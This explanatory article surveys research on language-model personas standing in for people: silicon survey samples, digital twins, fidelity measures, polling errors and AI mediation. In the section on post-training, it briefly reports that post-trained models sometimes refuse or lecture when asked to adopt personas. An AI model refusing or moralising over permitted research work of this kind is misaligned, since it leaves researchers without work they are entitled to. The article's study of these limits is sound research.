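# Simulated people as stand-ins for human stakeholders: language-model personas in social and ethical research

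## What a simulated stakeholder is

A simulated stakeholder is an artificial stand-in for someone affected by a decision. Researchers write a persona, which is a description of a person, a group or a moral outlook, and instruct a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) to answer as that person or group would. They have used personas to fill in opinion surveys, staff mock ethics committees, run negotiations and raise the concerns of people absent from a meeting. A model produces hundreds of answers in minutes at little cost, including answers for kinds of people who are hard to recruit. How much researchers can learn about real people from those answers depends on how the model produces text, what went into the persona and what they want to conclude.

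The practice took its present shape in 2023. That February, Argyle and colleagues (2023), in *Out of One, Many*, introduced the term "silicon samples" for sets of simulated respondents meant to match a human population. Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, instead simulated behaviour over time, placing 25 characters in a town resembling a computer game. Each character began as a one-paragraph description. Software around the language model kept a written record of what happened to the character, condensed it into general conclusions and used those to draw up plans. When the researchers specified that one character wanted to hold a Valentine's Day party, invitations spread through the town over two simulated days and several characters turned up at the right time. The researchers tested whether the behaviour looked believable, which is a lower standard than matching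 what any actual person does. They recommended that such agents complement human stakeholders in design work, not replace them.

### How a language model answers as someone else

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary cut down to four words. The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To produce a survey answer or a speech in a debate, the program draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text.

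The text that the user supplies is the prompt. Many systems put a standing instruction, the system prompt, ahead of it, and a persona can go in either place. Temperature is a setting that makes the random draw more or less predictable. The model first computes a score u for each candidate word, and the probability of word i is then

p(i) = exp(uᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / τ)

where τ is the temperature. The probabilities above are those at τ = 1. Lowering τ to 0.1 lifts "all" to 0.95, so that the program writes nearly the same thing every time. Raising it to 10 leaves the four words almost level, between 0.23 and 0.27.

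In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. In post-training, developers turn this text predictor into an assistant by training it on instructions paired with suitable responses, and then steering it towards the responses that human raters prefer.

Pre-training probably makes personas possible. Predicting how an argument on a web forum continues requires some model of the people arguing, including their aims and style. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a pre-trained model can therefore simulate many characters, and that post-training refines one of them, the helpful Assistant that users normally talk to. On this account, a persona in the prompt makes the model more likely to continue with a different character's words. The researchers are unsure how complete this account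 is.

Post-training has mixed effects on this kind of work. Lyman, Hepner and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research*, report from earlier studies that it makes a model more likely to adopt an assigned persona, but also makes its answers less varied and sometimes causes refusals or moral lectures. The loss of variety can be large. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, five personas and 20 opinion questions, and ran each pairing of persona and question 50 times. In 57% of the pairings, all 50 answers were the same.

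Raising the temperature does little to fix this. In a separate test, Jang and colleagues asked the model to pick between options in fixed proportions, such as 70 to 30. On some of these tasks, the scores of the top two options were more than 14 points apart, which gives the second option roughly a one-in-a-million chance of being picked. Restoring the 70–30 split would require a temperature near 17, but the interface allows a maximum of 2. With OLMo 2, an open model whose developers released every training stage, the mismatch grew at each step of post-training. GPT-4o did better when it described the spread of opinion directly. Jang and colleagues asked it once per question how the public divides, over 100 questions, and its error against real survey results was less than half that of 100 pooled persona answers. Personas may therefore be the worse tool for a simple population estimate, but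 they are still necessary for simulating a debate or a negotiation.

A persona's attributes also shape a model's answers more strongly than the same attributes shape a real person's opinions. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) wrote a persona for each of 14,000 respondents to a European survey, using their recorded attributes. They then compared the answers of two models (Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini) to 15 attitude questions with the respondents' own. Among the real people, the attributes accounted for about 19% of the variation in answers. The same attributes produced 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in the models' answers. The models relied on a few cues, above all personal values, and usually on the one closest in meaning to the question. When the researchers deleted the most influential cue, the second most influential replaced it for 13 of the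 15 questions. Most of the disagreement among real people who share a profile is missing from the models' answers. This is one form of what researchers call flattening, which is portraying a group's members as more alike than they are.

### Where a persona comes from

Personas draw on four sources. The prompts below are invented and much shorter than most real ones.

| Source | Example |
|---|---|
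| Demographic facts | You are a 52-year-old woman who lives in a small town and left school at 16. Should the minimum wage rise? |
| One person's own record | You told an interviewer that your father lost his job when you were nine and that you distrust banks. Answer the next question as you would. |
| An ethical theory or role | You sit on a hospital committee and hold that some duties bind whatever the outcome. Which patient should get the bed? |
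| A transcript of what a group said | Here is an hour of a council's discussion of a bus route. Name someone it affects who is not in the room, and ask that person's questions. |

*Anamnesis* (2026), a platform for simulated surveys, replaces the usual one-line description of a persona with a life story of several paragraphs invented by a pre-trained model. It then selects stories so that the mix of traits such as age and party loyalty matches a target population. Each persona still describes a type of person rather than a specific individual.

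A digital twin is a persona built from one real person's record. It allows a much harder test because that person can answer the same question. Toubia and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, collected records from 2,058 Americans, who spent an average of 2.42 hours answering 500 questions. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) prints part of a persona made from these records, which is a long list of survey questions, each with its options and the person's answer. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, used interviews that lasted about two hours and produced about 6,500 words per person. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes every twin as a "lossy representation" of its original, because no record captures everything about a person.

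A persona based on an ethical theory or a role may not be modeled on any real person. *Simulating Ethics* (Zohny, 2025) assembles debating panels from personas such as a deontologist (who judges acts by duties), a consequentialist (who judges them by results) and a disability rights advocate. On the Uehiro Oxford Institute's blog, Zohny adds the practical outlook of a bedside nurse. A philosopher can check whether the deontologist argues like one, but the advocate and the nurse are harder to check because real advocates and nurses disagree among themselves, and each persona represents only one version of the role.

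Unlike the other sources, a transcript does not require the researcher to decide beforehand whom to simulate. The tool in *The Empty Chair* (2025) takes a live transcript of a discussion and a little background, and generates three personas of people whom the outcome may affect. Its designers had watched students at an earlier assembly struggle to play roles written in advance.

### Three levels of fidelity

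Fidelity is how closely simulated answers match human ones. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) distinguishes three levels of fidelity. Suppose five people rate a proposal from 0 to 100, and two simulations are meant to reproduce their ratings.

| | Person A | Person B | Person C | Person D | Person E | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 | 50 |
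| Simulation 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Simulation 2 | 90 | 10 | 70 | 30 | 50 | 50 |

Simulation 1 has only item-mean fidelity, meaning that its average answer to the question (the item) is right, but it makes a divided group look unanimous. Simulation 2 also has distributional fidelity, because its answers are spread out exactly as the real ones are. It lacks individual fidelity, which requires each simulated answer to match that of the particular person imitated. For example, it represents Person A, the strongest opponent, as the strongest supporter.

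The choice of score matters here. Simulation 1 misses each person by 24 points on average and Simulation 2 by 40, so a researcher who reports only the average error will prefer the simulation that gives everyone the same answer. Ahn and colleagues found that few studies look deeper. Of 52 empirical papers that put simulated answers to use, 35 tested the item mean and no higher level, 11 tested the distribution, and 6 compared predictions with each participant's own answers over several questions. None of those 6 reported whether the simulation beat a guess of the average answer for everybody. (Part of each person's distance from the average is noise that no method could predict.)

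*Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports that prompts which improved the match with individuals could worsen the match with the distribution. The study covered only two questions and 340 respondents, but its advice to check the two matches separately also follows from the arithmetic above.

All three levels concern one question at a time, and a simulation can get every question right but still combine the answers wrongly. It might produce the correct shares of churchgoers and socialists but pair the two traits in ways that hardly any real person does. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) measured how far each real respondent's full set of answers was from the nearest simulated set. In its main tests, six models all did worse than a crude baseline that drew every answer independently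 from the human totals.

### Four uses, and the evidence each needs

Estimating what a group thinks depends on fidelity more than any other use does. It requires a human benchmark, which is a set of answers from real members of that group, and the comparison has to be at the same level as the claim. A matching mean supports a claim about the average, but a claim about how divided people are requires a matching distribution, and a forecast for a named person requires individual fidelity. Researchers most want simulations where no benchmark exists, so they often check a model on one set of questions and then trust it on related ones. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, argue that such a check cannot rule out systematic bias on the new questions. They cite a replication of 156 experiments in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main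 effects, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. They consider exploration a safer use, in which simulated answers help researchers choose which study to run and human participants then supply the evidence.

Researchers who study how disagreement develops have personas argue, bargain or vote over several rounds and watch whether positions move. A simulation could start with accurate positions and still converge far too easily, so researchers should compare it with human groups that went through the same procedure, looking at who moved, how far and what preceded the move. They also need many runs, because each word depends on the words before it and one chance draw early in a debate can change the rest. Without human groups, the findings are about language models, which are a legitimate subject. *Executable Human Study Programs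 with Silicon Participants* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) likewise requires a demonstrated correspondence with people for claims about people, but not for claims about AI behaviour.

Argument surfacing uses personas to bring up reasons and concerns without claiming how many people hold them, so the three levels of fidelity do not apply. Its value depends on whether the points are relevant, whether they would otherwise have been missed, and whether members of the affected group recognise them as their own. Judging the last of these requires asking some of those members, since a persona can raise several sensible objections and still omit the one they care about most.

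The remaining use is changing how human readers think or feel, for instance by having them talk with a persona who would lose from a policy they support. Evidence that this works has to come from the readers. An experiment would randomly assign them to talk with the persona or read a plain list of the same arguments, and measure their views before and after. A positive result wouldn't show that the persona is accurate, because one that badly misrepresents its group could also change readers' views, and could even be more persuasive by being a caricature.

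### Personas and mediators

Language models also mediate between real people, a role easily confused with standing in for them because research on deliberation uses both. The best-known mediator is the Habermas Machine, which its developers at Google DeepMind and their co-authors describe in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026). Participants write their own opinions on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafts many group statements. A second uses each participant's text to predict how they would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose which drafts go back to the group. Participants rank these, criticise the winner and receive a revision. In the experiments, participants endorsed the machine's statements more than those of human mediators, and the groups were less divided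 afterwards.

The second model imitates particular people, so the Habermas Machine contains a simulation. But those people take part in the process and read the result, so if a wrong prediction leads to a poor draft, they can reject it. With a simulated stakeholder, there is usually no real person who can object that the simulation misstates their views.

Mediation still requires participants to read, write and come back as the discussion moves on. *Habermolt* (2026) addresses this burden by delegating the deliberation to AI representatives. Their role falls between those of mediator and persona. Each representative has a real person behind it, as in mediation, but speaks in that person's absence, as a persona does.

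## Simulated survey samples and public opinion

Opinion surveys provided the first large test of simulated respondents because an old survey contains both a description of each respondent and the answers that person gave. Researchers can give a model the description, withhold the answers, and check how closely the simulated results match the real ones.

### From survey records to backstories

Argyle and colleagues used the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of voters, as their human benchmark for the 2012, 2016 and 2020 presidential elections. They rewrote each respondent's record as a short first-person backstory with details including race, gender, age, ideology, party, interest in politics and churchgoing. Here is an invented example: "I am a white woman. I am 61 years old. I am conservative and a strong Republican. I go to church every week."

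The model was GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 without post-training, so the researchers ended each backstory with an unfinished sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for" and recorded the probability that each candidate's name came next. If the model gave Trump 0.30 and Clinton 0.10, with the rest going to other words, Trump's share of the two would be 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75. Because that is above one half, the persona would count as a Trump voter.

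"Out of One, Many" uses the term algorithmic fidelity for how well a model reproduces the relationships between ideas and attitudes in particular groups of people, and it sets four criteria. In a "social science Turing test", readers should be unable to tell generated answers from human ones. Backward continuity means that a reader could infer from an answer what sort of person is supposed to have given it. Forward continuity means that the answer follows naturally from the persona's backstory in form, tone and content. Pattern correspondence means that the answers, taken together, show the same relationships between views, traits and behaviour as human data.

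To test the criteria that depend on readers, the researchers showed 2,873 people lists of words describing Democrats and Republicans, some written by survey respondents and some by GPT-3 personas. The readers judged 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of the GPT-3 lists to be written by humans. To test pattern correspondence, the researchers gave the model all but one of a respondent's answers to a set of questions and had it supply the missing one. The strength of the links between answers, measured from 0 to 1, differed from the human figures by less than 0.03 on average.

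The vote predictions became the best-known result. The table compares the Republican share of the two-party vote among ANES respondents with GPT-3's average probability of a Republican vote. The last column gives the correlation between simulated and reported votes across individual respondents.

| Election | Survey | GPT-3 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 40.4% | 39.1% | 0.90 |
| 2016 | 47.7% | 43.2% | 0.92 |
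| 2020 | 41.2% | 47.2% | 0.94 |

GPT-3's training text ended before the 2020 election, so the model could not have learned the result from it. But 2020 has both the highest correlation and the worst estimate of the total, six points too favourable to Trump. A correlation measures how well the model sorts people into the right order and reveals little about how many fall on each side. The sorting was also fairly easy, because a backstory that identifies someone as a strong Republican almost reveals their vote. *AI-generated survey data*, a researcher's online notes on this literature, reports that the method failed for independents, whose backstories lack that clue.

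### Right averages, wrong spread

Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*. The personas rated 11 social and political groups on "feeling thermometers", which measure warmth towards a group on a scale from 0 to 100. Their average ratings were close to those in the 2016 and 2020 ANES.

The personas' ratings varied less than the human ones, however, and the relationships within the data were often wrong. Political scientists commonly use such ratings to estimate how warmth towards a group changes with age, education or party when other traits stay the same. Bisbee and colleagues calculated these estimates from both sets of answers. The simulated estimate differed significantly from the human one in 48% of cases, and in 32% of those it had the opposite sign. A researcher relying on the personas would therefore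 have got the direction of the relationship wrong in about 15% of all cases. This pattern correspondence is much worse than GPT-3's, although the model, questions and measure were different.

The narrow spread also makes the results look more certain than they are. For a sample of n answers with spread s and a constant bias b, the expected squared error of the average is

b² + s²/n

A pollster's margin of error reflects sampling error but not bias. In a random sample of 1,000 people who divide evenly on a yes-or-no question, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points. A researcher can reduce it to 0.16 by generating 100,000 personas overnight, but if the model leans 8 points to one side, the estimate will still be about 8 points off. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents in Social Science Research* (2025) questions whether this way of calculating error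 applies to personas at all. The paper argues that a model told to be a 30-year-old Midwestern farmer does not draw from the population of such farmers, but imitates what one might say based on traces in its training data.

Small changes in the wording of the prompt altered ChatGPT's answers. Bisbee and colleagues also got significantly different results from the same prompt in April and July 2023, presumably because OpenAI had updated the model in between. If so, anyone repeating the study later would have been testing a different model without knowing it.

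Newer simulations can be steadier, at least over short periods. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), a post on a German research centre's blog, describes how Steffen Jahn and colleagues ran the same survey on plant-based meat in three weekly waves. They collected three samples of real people and generated 21 simulated datasets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini, covering 123 survey variables. The simulated samples came to match one another well, but they did not match the human samples as closely. Repeating a simulation can therefore show that it is stable but not that it is accurate, because a model with the same bias every week would also produce consistent results.

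### How large the errors are now

Studies measure simulation error in different ways, so their results are hard to compare. Suppose 40% of real people agree with a statement, 35% disagree and 25% are unsure, while the simulation gives 55%, 35% and 10%. The differences are 15, 0 and 15 points. Half their sum is 15, which is the percentage of simulated answers that would have to change for the two sets to match. Their average is 10. If a pollster reports the lead of "agree" over "disagree", the error is 15 points, because the simulated lead is 20 and the real lead is 5.

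An overall score can also hide errors that cancel out. If a population has equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and 70% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans support a policy, total support is 55%. A simulation that estimates 90% and 20% gets the same total, but it is off by 20 points for each party, widens the gap between them from 30 points to 70, and makes each party look more united than it is.

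Chapekis, Lau and colleagues (September 2026) at the Pew Research Center, a large American polling organisation, found errors of this kind in the most prominent recent test. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* compared surveys of digital twins with high-quality human polls and concluded that the simulated surveys estimate the public mood poorly and are especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. In the chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, the researchers report that the simulated responses tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. Both tendencies appear in the invented example above, where a 70% majority among Democrats became 90%.

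A simulation's accuracy for particular groups matters as much as its overall accuracy. If it is least reliable for Black adults, an organisation that uses it to find out how a policy would affect minorities is relying on it where it works worst. Correcting for the average error would not help, because the average comes mostly from larger groups.

Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people, has measured errors of the same type. It interviews a nationally representative sample of adults (2,000 in its *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*), writes a persona for each respondent from demographic and political details, and gives the personas to an OpenAI model. FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) quotes the results of an early round, which the company ran with the polling analyst G. Elliott Morris. The simulations missed the real figures for approval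 of President Trump and for voting intentions in congressional elections by 4 to 23 points, depending on the model. The error averaged about 8 points for the main demographic groups and reached 15 for Black respondents' disapproval of Trump. About 3% of the real people said they didn't know, an answer that even the best model almost never gave.

Verasight later tried to build the strongest simulation it could. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, the company reports that the simulated totals were only about 2 points off on familiar questions, but as much as 12.8 points off on others. An error of 2 points would be respectable for a human poll, but the difference supports the warning by Hullman and colleagues against trusting a model on new questions because it did well on others.

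Pew and Verasight both have a stake in human surveys. Two days before the Pew study came out, Deane (2026) assured readers in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* that "Real people, not machines, answer our surveys." Replications by researchers with no such stake would therefore be useful, though Pew made its work easier to check by publishing its prompts and the full list of details in its profiles. The independent academic findings described above are also consistent with Pew's and Verasight's results.

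Market research has produced better results. Suchecki and Florès describe a method that PyMC Labs developed with Colgate-Palmolive, in which a persona reacts to a product idea in its own words and software converts the text into a rating by comparing it with reference statements. Over 57 surveys of personal-care products, the simulation reproduced the ranking of the products about 90% as well as a repeat of the human survey would have. The spread of ratings was also realistic, so the narrow spread in other studies may come partly from making the model pick a number. A company choosing which of several toothpastes to develop needs only the ranking, which is much easier to get right than the percentage of people who will buy one.

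### When the persona dictates the answer

The exaggerated group differences have a plausible explanation in the outsized influence of a persona's attributes, which Suchecki and Florès measured in their European study and call over-determination. Their account can be written as two lines:

human answer = f(x) + e

simulated answer ≈ g(x) + d

x stands for the attributes in the persona, and f(x) for the typical answer of real people who have them. The term e is everything else about the individual, such as experience, mood or a remark heard that morning. The model has its own version of the typical answer, g(x), and a general lean, d, which differs from model to model, but it has nothing corresponding to e.

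Suchecki and Florès estimated the typical answer for each profile. The models' answers correlated with it at 0.59 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 0.55 (GPT-5-mini), compared with 0.44 for the answers of real people with those profiles. The models were therefore better than real people at giving the answer expected from someone with a given profile. Their correlations with the answers of the particular individual behind each persona were only 0.28 and 0.26. Running the same persona again did not reproduce the missing individual differences, since the variation between runs was just 12% of the human variation that the profile leaves unexplained.

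The models' answers also followed fewer patterns than those of real respondents. The researchers measured how many dimensions were needed to describe the answers to all 15 questions, from 1 if every answer depended on a single left–right scale to 15 if every answer were unrelated to the others. The result was 9.7 for the real respondents and 5.0 and 5.3 for the two models. In *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, Barrie and Cerina (2026) compared 28 models with human respondents on 52 attitude questions from the 2024 General Social Survey in the United States, and also found that the models distort how beliefs relate to one another.

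This helps explain the early success with vote choice. When a backstory names a party, g(x) is nearly enough to predict the vote, because most partisans vote for their party. The same rule will produce near-unanimous blocs on questions that divide partisans of the same party. Adding more details to the persona may not help, because the model may follow those too closely as well. Leaving out an important detail can be worse. In another analysis of the European data, which Suchecki and Florès cite, the simulated national averages had a median correlation of −0.03 with the real ones until the researcher told the model which country each persona lived in, which raised it to 0.52.

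In *Frontiers in Making up People*, the computer scientist Ben Recht (2026) jokes that a language model gives the same answers for all computer science professors in their forties who write a blog, then asks whether the fault lies with the model or the questions. It is odd to ask anyone to imagine a "person with demographics". A human actor given only an age, a job and a political party would probably fall back on the typical case too. But survey researchers don't have to imagine their respondents, and can record untypical answers when people give them.

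### Measurement or forecast

Recht also asks whether a poll is a measurement or a forecast. A measurement has to refer to a quantity that exists now, such as the share of voters who would choose a candidate today. A forecast predicts a number that will be known later, such as the count of ballots. Recht thinks forecasting is much more solid than measurement, and points out that nobody needs to talk to voters to predict an election. Many experts rely on "fundamentals" such as economic growth, incumbency and the president's approval rating. On this view, a silicon sample needs no respondents either if its predictions come true. Recht considers language models excellent at prediction and cites new work by the economist Eva Vivalt, who found that they forecast the results of randomised trials with surprising accuracy.

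This defence of simulated election forecasts is fair, but such forecasts are only a small part of what pollsters do. No later event will show how many people thought in October that the minimum wage should rise. A company could test its simulation as a forecast of what a human poll would find, but the human poll would then be the standard, and somebody would still have to conduct one from time to time. Even the fundamentals depend on respondents, since a president's approval rating comes from polls. A forecaster may also do better without personas, as GPT-4o did when it estimated public opinion directly.

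Human polls also rely heavily on models, which is a harder objection for their defenders to answer. Few people answer surveys and those who do are unrepresentative, so pollsters adjust the results. If people without a degree make up 60% of adults but only 40% of respondents, each of their answers counts one and a half times. Pollsters must also decide which traits to adjust for and who is likely to vote. In *All polls are models now*, Morris (2026) argues that pollsters should be much more open about the errors this can introduce. He cites a Democratic Senate primary in New Hampshire that Chris Pappas won by 32 points, after one university poll had put him ahead by 13.

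Recht wonders which to believe when a silicon sample and an online panel disagree. AI may have written some of the panel's responses too. The Pew Research Center warns in a question-and-answer page on polling that bad actors use AI to fake survey responses on a large scale. If a simulation matched such a panel, it would partly be matching answers from another chatbot.

Still, a weighted poll can detect changes in opinion that a silicon sample may miss. Weighting changes how much each answer counts, but the answers themselves are new information. If a scandal turns people against a governor this week, some respondents will say so. A persona's answers will reflect the scandal only if the model's training data or prompt includes it, and even then they will be predictions of how such a person would react.

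### The 2026 midterm elections

Checking simulated polls against an election result avoids the argument about benchmarks, because the vote count does not depend on a survey panel. In *Polling Without People*, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) simulated a week of polling for the House of Representatives before the American midterms of November 2026. They tried to make the personas answer as people do, using psychological research that divides answering a survey question into steps such as recalling relevant facts and forming a judgement. Each persona had an invented biography and memories of important events, and some also received news. The researchers then used multilevel regression and post-stratification, a standard polling technique that estimates the vote of each type of person and weights the estimates by how many people of that type live in each district.

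The richer personas produced a more Democratic estimate than personas built from demographic facts alone. Contemporary polls suggested that this shift was in the right direction but too large. The simulation put the Democrats ahead by 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 in the polling average. Personas given news leaned further towards the Democrats than those without it, though the uncertainty was large. Jonaitis and colleagues describe leftward bias as a persistent problem and do not regard the exercise as a conclusive test of predictive accuracy.

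*A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (Keeter, 2026) found that the polls had the direction of the election right but generally understated the Democrats' advantage. The simulation's distance from the polls therefore overstates its distance from the actual result. Even so, the simulation would have been closer than the polling average only if the actual Democratic lead had been more than 13.7 points, halfway between the two estimates.

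Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compares simulated surveys and polling averages with the results of 14 Senate races. It scores each method by its root-mean-square error, which gives large misses more weight. On the margin between the two main candidates, the simulated surveys had an error of 8.3 points and polling averages from the same day had an error of 6.4. An error in the margin is twice the error in a candidate's share, so these figures correspond to about 4.2 and 3.2 points of the vote. The human polls did slightly better, but 14 races in a single election are a small sample, and one national swing can push all the errors the same way.

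Forecasters cannot simply measure a model's lean and subtract it, because the lean is not constant. Boelaert and colleagues, in 2025 research summarised by Suchecki and Florès, found that its direction varies unpredictably from topic to topic. It also changes between models. GPT-3 was six points too favourable to Trump in 2020, so anyone who had used that result to correct the 2026 personas would have pushed their estimate even further towards the Democrats.

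## Digital twins of individual people

Researchers build digital twins to capture what a demographic profile leaves out about a person. One team reports that its twins are 85% as accurate as the people they imitate, while another finds an average correlation of only 0.2 between the twins' answers and the real people's answers. Both figures are correct, and they differ partly because the teams measured accuracy differently and partly because they asked different questions.

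### Twins built from interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built twins of 1,052 American adults for *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, the original version of the interview study mentioned earlier. An AI interviewer spoke with each person for about two hours, following a script that sociologists had written for the American Voices Project. The script starts with the person's life story and later covers subjects such as race and policing. Software kept notes on each person's answers and used them to generate follow-up questions, about 82 per interview.

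Creating a twin from an interview was simple. The researchers put the whole transcript into the prompt and told the model to imitate that person. Twins and participants then completed the same tasks, which included 177 questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), a test of the "Big Five" personality traits, five economic games played for real money, and five published experiments. Two weeks later, the participants did everything except the interview again, because people do not always give the same answer twice. The headline figure is a ratio:

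normalised accuracy = twin's agreement with the person / person's agreement with their own earlier answers

For the GSS, this was 68.85% / 81.25%, or about 0.85. The twins therefore matched about 69% of the answers, not 85%.

The ratio allows for people's inconsistency, but it is easy to misread. Random guessing would have matched 27% of the answers and scored 0.33. Twins built from only age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71, so the interview added 0.14. A twin can also score above 1. Suppose someone gives their usual answer to a yes-or-no question 90% of the time. Their answers on two occasions will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a twin that always gave the usual answer would match them 90% of the time and score 1.10 (0.90 / 0.82).

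Park and colleagues have since rerun the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model from Anthropic, and changed the paper's title to *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They also dropped 27 GSS questions that were too similar to questions in the interview. For each source, the table shows how many of the participants' answers to the remaining 150 questions it matched.

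| Source of the answers | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Twin given age, gender, race, party and ideology | 60.4% |
| Twin given the interview | 69.4% |
| Twin given the interview and the person's other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

The interview closes nearly half of the gap between the demographic twin's accuracy and the person's own consistency, and the interview and survey answers together close about two thirds. Some of this improvement is retrieval, since the interviews contain the answer to about one GSS question in ten. For another four in ten, they contain information the model can reason from. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

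The twins did much worse at predicting behavior in the games. No twin predicted how much money people would give or keep better than guessing the average choice for everyone. The twins also exaggerated the effects of the five experiments, typically by a factor of about five. A researcher who used the interview twins to plan four of those experiments would have recruited 3 to 20 people per group, when the real effects required 21 to 145.

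Three of the researchers later founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of human behaviour. They designed the study and collected the data before founding the company, but made the revisions afterwards. Outsiders cannot check the interviews, which the team keeps private because a person's life story is hard to anonymise.

### A public dataset and 19 new studies

Toubia and colleagues assembled Twin-2K-500 partly so that anyone could test digital twins on open data. Participants answered the 500 questions in three waves, each about a week apart. In a fourth wave they repeated 88 questions, which came from classic experiments on biased judgement and a study of what people would pay for products. The researchers left these 88 out of the personas and used them as the test. For a numerical question they defined accuracy as

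accuracy = 1 − |prediction − answer| / range of the scale

so that a prediction of 6 for someone who answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83. The twins averaged 71.7% and the participants' own repeated answers 81.7%, a ratio of about 88%. Random guessing scored 59.2%.

The twins reproduced only about half of the effects that the experiments had found in people. In one experiment, designed to show how a high or low number can influence a later estimate, participants estimated how many African countries belong to the United Nations. Almost 99% of the twins gave the correct answer, 54, which left little room for the number to influence their estimates. In another task, participants could take a vaccine with a 5% risk of death to avoid a flu with a 10% risk. About 45% of the people refused the vaccine, but only 4% of the twins did.

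Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then ran a much harder test, known as the megastudy. They invited Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects such as hiring algorithms, luxury goods, privacy and misinformation. The team included Toubia and others who had built the dataset, and it published its plans in advance. Many of the materials were new, so they could not have been in the model's training data. For each twin, GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, was given the participant's full record, about 128,000 characters, and answered the same questions.

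| Information in the persona | Accuracy | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None (the model's own answers) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Adding hundreds of a person's answers to 14 demographic facts barely improved the twins' accuracy. It did improve the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's answers, which measures how well the twins tell people apart on a given outcome. The correlation was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes but still weak, and Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence. If both sets of answers follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.2 means that about 56% of the people whom the twins place in the upper half belong there, compared with 50% by chance.

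The researchers then looked for patterns in the errors and described five distortions.

| Distortion | Evidence in the megastudy |
|---|---|
| Insufficient individuation | On 154 of 164 outcomes, twins' answers varied less than people's. They were closer to the answers the model gave with no persona (17.5% of the scale apart on average) than to the real person's (25.2%). |
| Stereotyping | Twins' answers were closer still to those of personas with only demographic facts (13.2%). |
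| Representation bias | Twins were more accurate for people with higher education and income, and for political moderates. |
| Ideological bias | Twins expressed more trust in other people than their originals did, and more acceptance of algorithms in hiring. |
| Hyper-rationality | Twins answered factual questions almost perfectly and favoured the choices that a textbook would recommend. |

The twins' hyper-rationality disappeared in some well-known experiments. People tend to stay with a preselected option, and twins showed this default effect strongly in a classic version of the experiment but not in a new one. The model's training data presumably included descriptions of the classic version. Validating twins on famous experiments can therefore overstate their accuracy, which is one reason to give more weight to the megastudy than to earlier tests.

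The evidence for representation bias is harder to interpret. In their rerun, Park and colleagues found that the twins were least accurate for the groups whose own answers changed most in two weeks, such as people with very low incomes. Part of the gap may therefore reflect less consistent answers rather than twins that represent those people less well. Either way, an organisation relying on the twins would get worse predictions for these groups.

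### Why accuracy misleads

Suppose three people rate a proposal 60, 70 and 80 out of 100. Guessing 70 for everyone is off by 10, 0 and 10 points, an average of 6.7, so its accuracy is 93.3% even though the guess contains no information about any individual. A twin that predicts 70, 80 and 90 is off by 10 points each time, so its accuracy is only 90%, even though it gets the order of the three people and the differences between them right.

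Dividing a twin's accuracy by people's own consistency does not solve the problem. Ahn and colleagues reconstructed the accuracy test of Twin-2K-500 and added an "item-mean baseline", which predicts each person's answer as the average of other participants' answers to that question. In this reconstruction, the twins reached 89.0% of the participants' own retest accuracy, while the baseline reached 92.6%.

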